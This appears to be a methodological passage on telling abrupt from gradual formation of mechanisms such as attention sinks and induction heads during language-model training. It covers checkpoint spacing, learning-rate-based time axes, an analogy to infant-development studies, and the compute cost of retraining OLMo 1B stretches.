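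A circuit forms abruptly if it forms within a short stretch of training, so a linear time axis is the natural choice. "Short" has to be relative to something, and the length of the run is a somewhat arbitrary standard. OLMo's gap of 147 billion tokens is about 5% of its run, but it would be about half of a run as long as Pythia's. The length of the plateau before a change is often a better standard, because it doesn't depend on when the developers decided to stop training.

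Another possible clock adds up the learning rates of all the updates so far:

$$\tau = \sum_i \eta_i$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$. In plain gradient descent with small steps, $\tau$ corresponds to the time $t$ in the saddle-point equations. It is most useful when the learning rate is changing. Suppose the rate rises steadily from zero to its peak over 2,000 steps. The first 1,000 steps then amount to 250 steps at the peak rate and the next 1,000 to 750, so a mechanism that grew steadily in $\tau$ would seem to speed up threefold. If a jump disappears on this clock, the learning rate schedule may be enough to explain it. The correspondence is looser for Adam.

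Models trained on the same number of tokens can be in different states if their learning rate schedules differ. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints from the longer run did consistently worse, including on mathematical reasoning. The shorter runs had completed their schedules, while the longer run still had most of its schedule left. The same mismatch affects the sink curves, because at about 264 billion tokens Pythia 1B was close to the end of its schedule, but OLMo 1B was less than a tenth of the way through its run.

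### What wide spacing does to infant development

Developmental psychologists have measured how much widely spaced observations can distort a series. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) used diaries in which the parents of 11 infants recorded each day which of 32 motor skills, such as crawling or standing, their child had shown. The researchers then removed days from the 261 usable series to imitate less frequent observation, and tried every possible starting day.

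| Interval between observations | Average number of switches between absent and present | Series that look like a single step |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 11.7 | 16% |
| One week | 2.5 | 59% |
| One month | 1.2 | 93% |

One infant stood for the first time and then stood every day, while another switched between standing and not standing 21 times. When observations were spaced about two weeks apart, the researchers could no longer distinguish the two histories.

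For continuous measurements, wide spacing makes abrupt changes look gradual. Adolph and colleagues describe earlier research in which daily measurements showed infants growing by as much as 1.65 cm in a day, with days or weeks of no growth in between. Quarterly or yearly measurements turn this into a smooth curve.

Both distortions can occur in neural networks. A record of whether a head passes an induction threshold, like the record of standing, could miss repeated crossings. A continuous score is more like height, since drawing a line between widely spaced checkpoints can hide short bursts of growth.

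Researchers can use the team's method to test the spacing of their own checkpoints by keeping every second checkpoint, then every fourth, from each possible starting point, and estimating the transition width each time. If the estimate is still shrinking as the spacing approaches the finest available, the checkpoints are too far apart to measure the width.

### Resampling a change

Adolph and colleagues point out a circular problem. Researchers need to know the shape of a change to choose the right spacing, but they need the right spacing to find the shape. With infants, a missed period is gone for good, but researchers can train a network through the same period again:

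1. Measure the mechanism's influence on a continuous scale at widely spaced checkpoints. Find the last checkpoint below 10% of the change and the first above 90%.
2. Measure any public checkpoints between those two.
3. Retrain from the checkpoint just before the steepest part, saving often enough to get at least ten checkpoints within the change. If it still fits in one gap, save more often and repeat.
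4. Repeat the process with other random seeds.
5. Compare how well a step, a logistic curve and a straight line fit each run.

Ai2 has already done something like the third step. After the original run, it produced checkpoints for every 1,000 steps of the first 37,000, as described in its *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of them to study when different abilities appear. The checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a change as short as the formation of induction heads would be hard to track with them, as it is with Pythia's.

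Faithful retraining requires both the saved weights and Adam's running averages for every weight, because restarting without the averages changes the first updates. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) continued training an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that came with these averages. Without them, researchers could restart a few hundred steps early, since with the settings on the OLMo 1B card, less than 1% of the old averages would remain after 100 steps. The disturbed updates could still alter the run.

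The learning rate should also follow the original schedule instead of a new one fitted to the shorter run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B for 100,000 steps and kept to the original schedule for the first 90,000. Reproducing a particular run requires the original data order too, and Ai2 released tools for this with *OLMo*. As a check, the retrained run should give nearly the same measurements as the original at the next public checkpoint.

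For the fourth step, researchers can repeat training by restarting copies of a single checkpoint, as in the test for chance alignment, or by starting again from new random weights. Starting from new weights tests whether the result holds beyond one run, but researchers must then search for the relevant heads again. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model with six seeds, and all six learned to retrieve a code word from the prompt, each with different heads. Researchers should also fit each run separately, because averaging runs smooths the results.

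The choice of curves matters in the last step. Adolph and colleagues recount that, for most children, a quadratic curve, which accelerates steadily, was found to fit word learning better than a logistic one. Many psychologists had previously believed that word learning suddenly speeds up at about 18 months. It would make sense to include a quadratic curve for networks too, and to fit every curve on the time axis that suits the claim.

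If no checkpoint falls within the change, a step and any sufficiently steep logistic curve will fit equally well. If checkpoints are frequent enough, the logistic curve will almost always fit better, because each update changes the weights only slightly. Researchers therefore learn most from the fitted width of the change and its uncertainty, which they can compare with the length of the preceding plateau.

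### What it would cost

The jump in OLMo 1B's attention sinks is a useful example. The weight files in Ai2's *OLMo-1B-0724-hf* repository total 5.1 GB, or about 1.28 billion weights at four bytes each. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The table assumes a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second and a checkpoint every 10 steps.

| Stretch to retrain | Tokens | GPU-hours | Checkpoints | Storage |
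|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole gap (70,000 steps) | 147 billion | 780 | 7,000 | 36 TB |
| 3,000 steps around the steepest part | 6.3 billion | 34 | 300 | 1.5 TB |

Starting with the 69 checkpoints that probably exist would therefore take much less compute and storage than retraining. They would take up about 350 GB. If sinks accumulated steadily across them, retraining is unnecessary. If most of the change falls between two of them, retraining 3,000 steps with five seeds would take about 170 GPU-hours and 7.7 TB. Checkpoints that include Adam's averages are three times as large, but researchers need only a few.

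They could also measure the share of sinks during training without saving the weights. Xu's test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, which would take about three seconds on the same GPU, compared with about 40 seconds for a training step. Testing after every step would add only about 8% to the training time. But without the saved weights, nobody could later run ablations or try a different measure.
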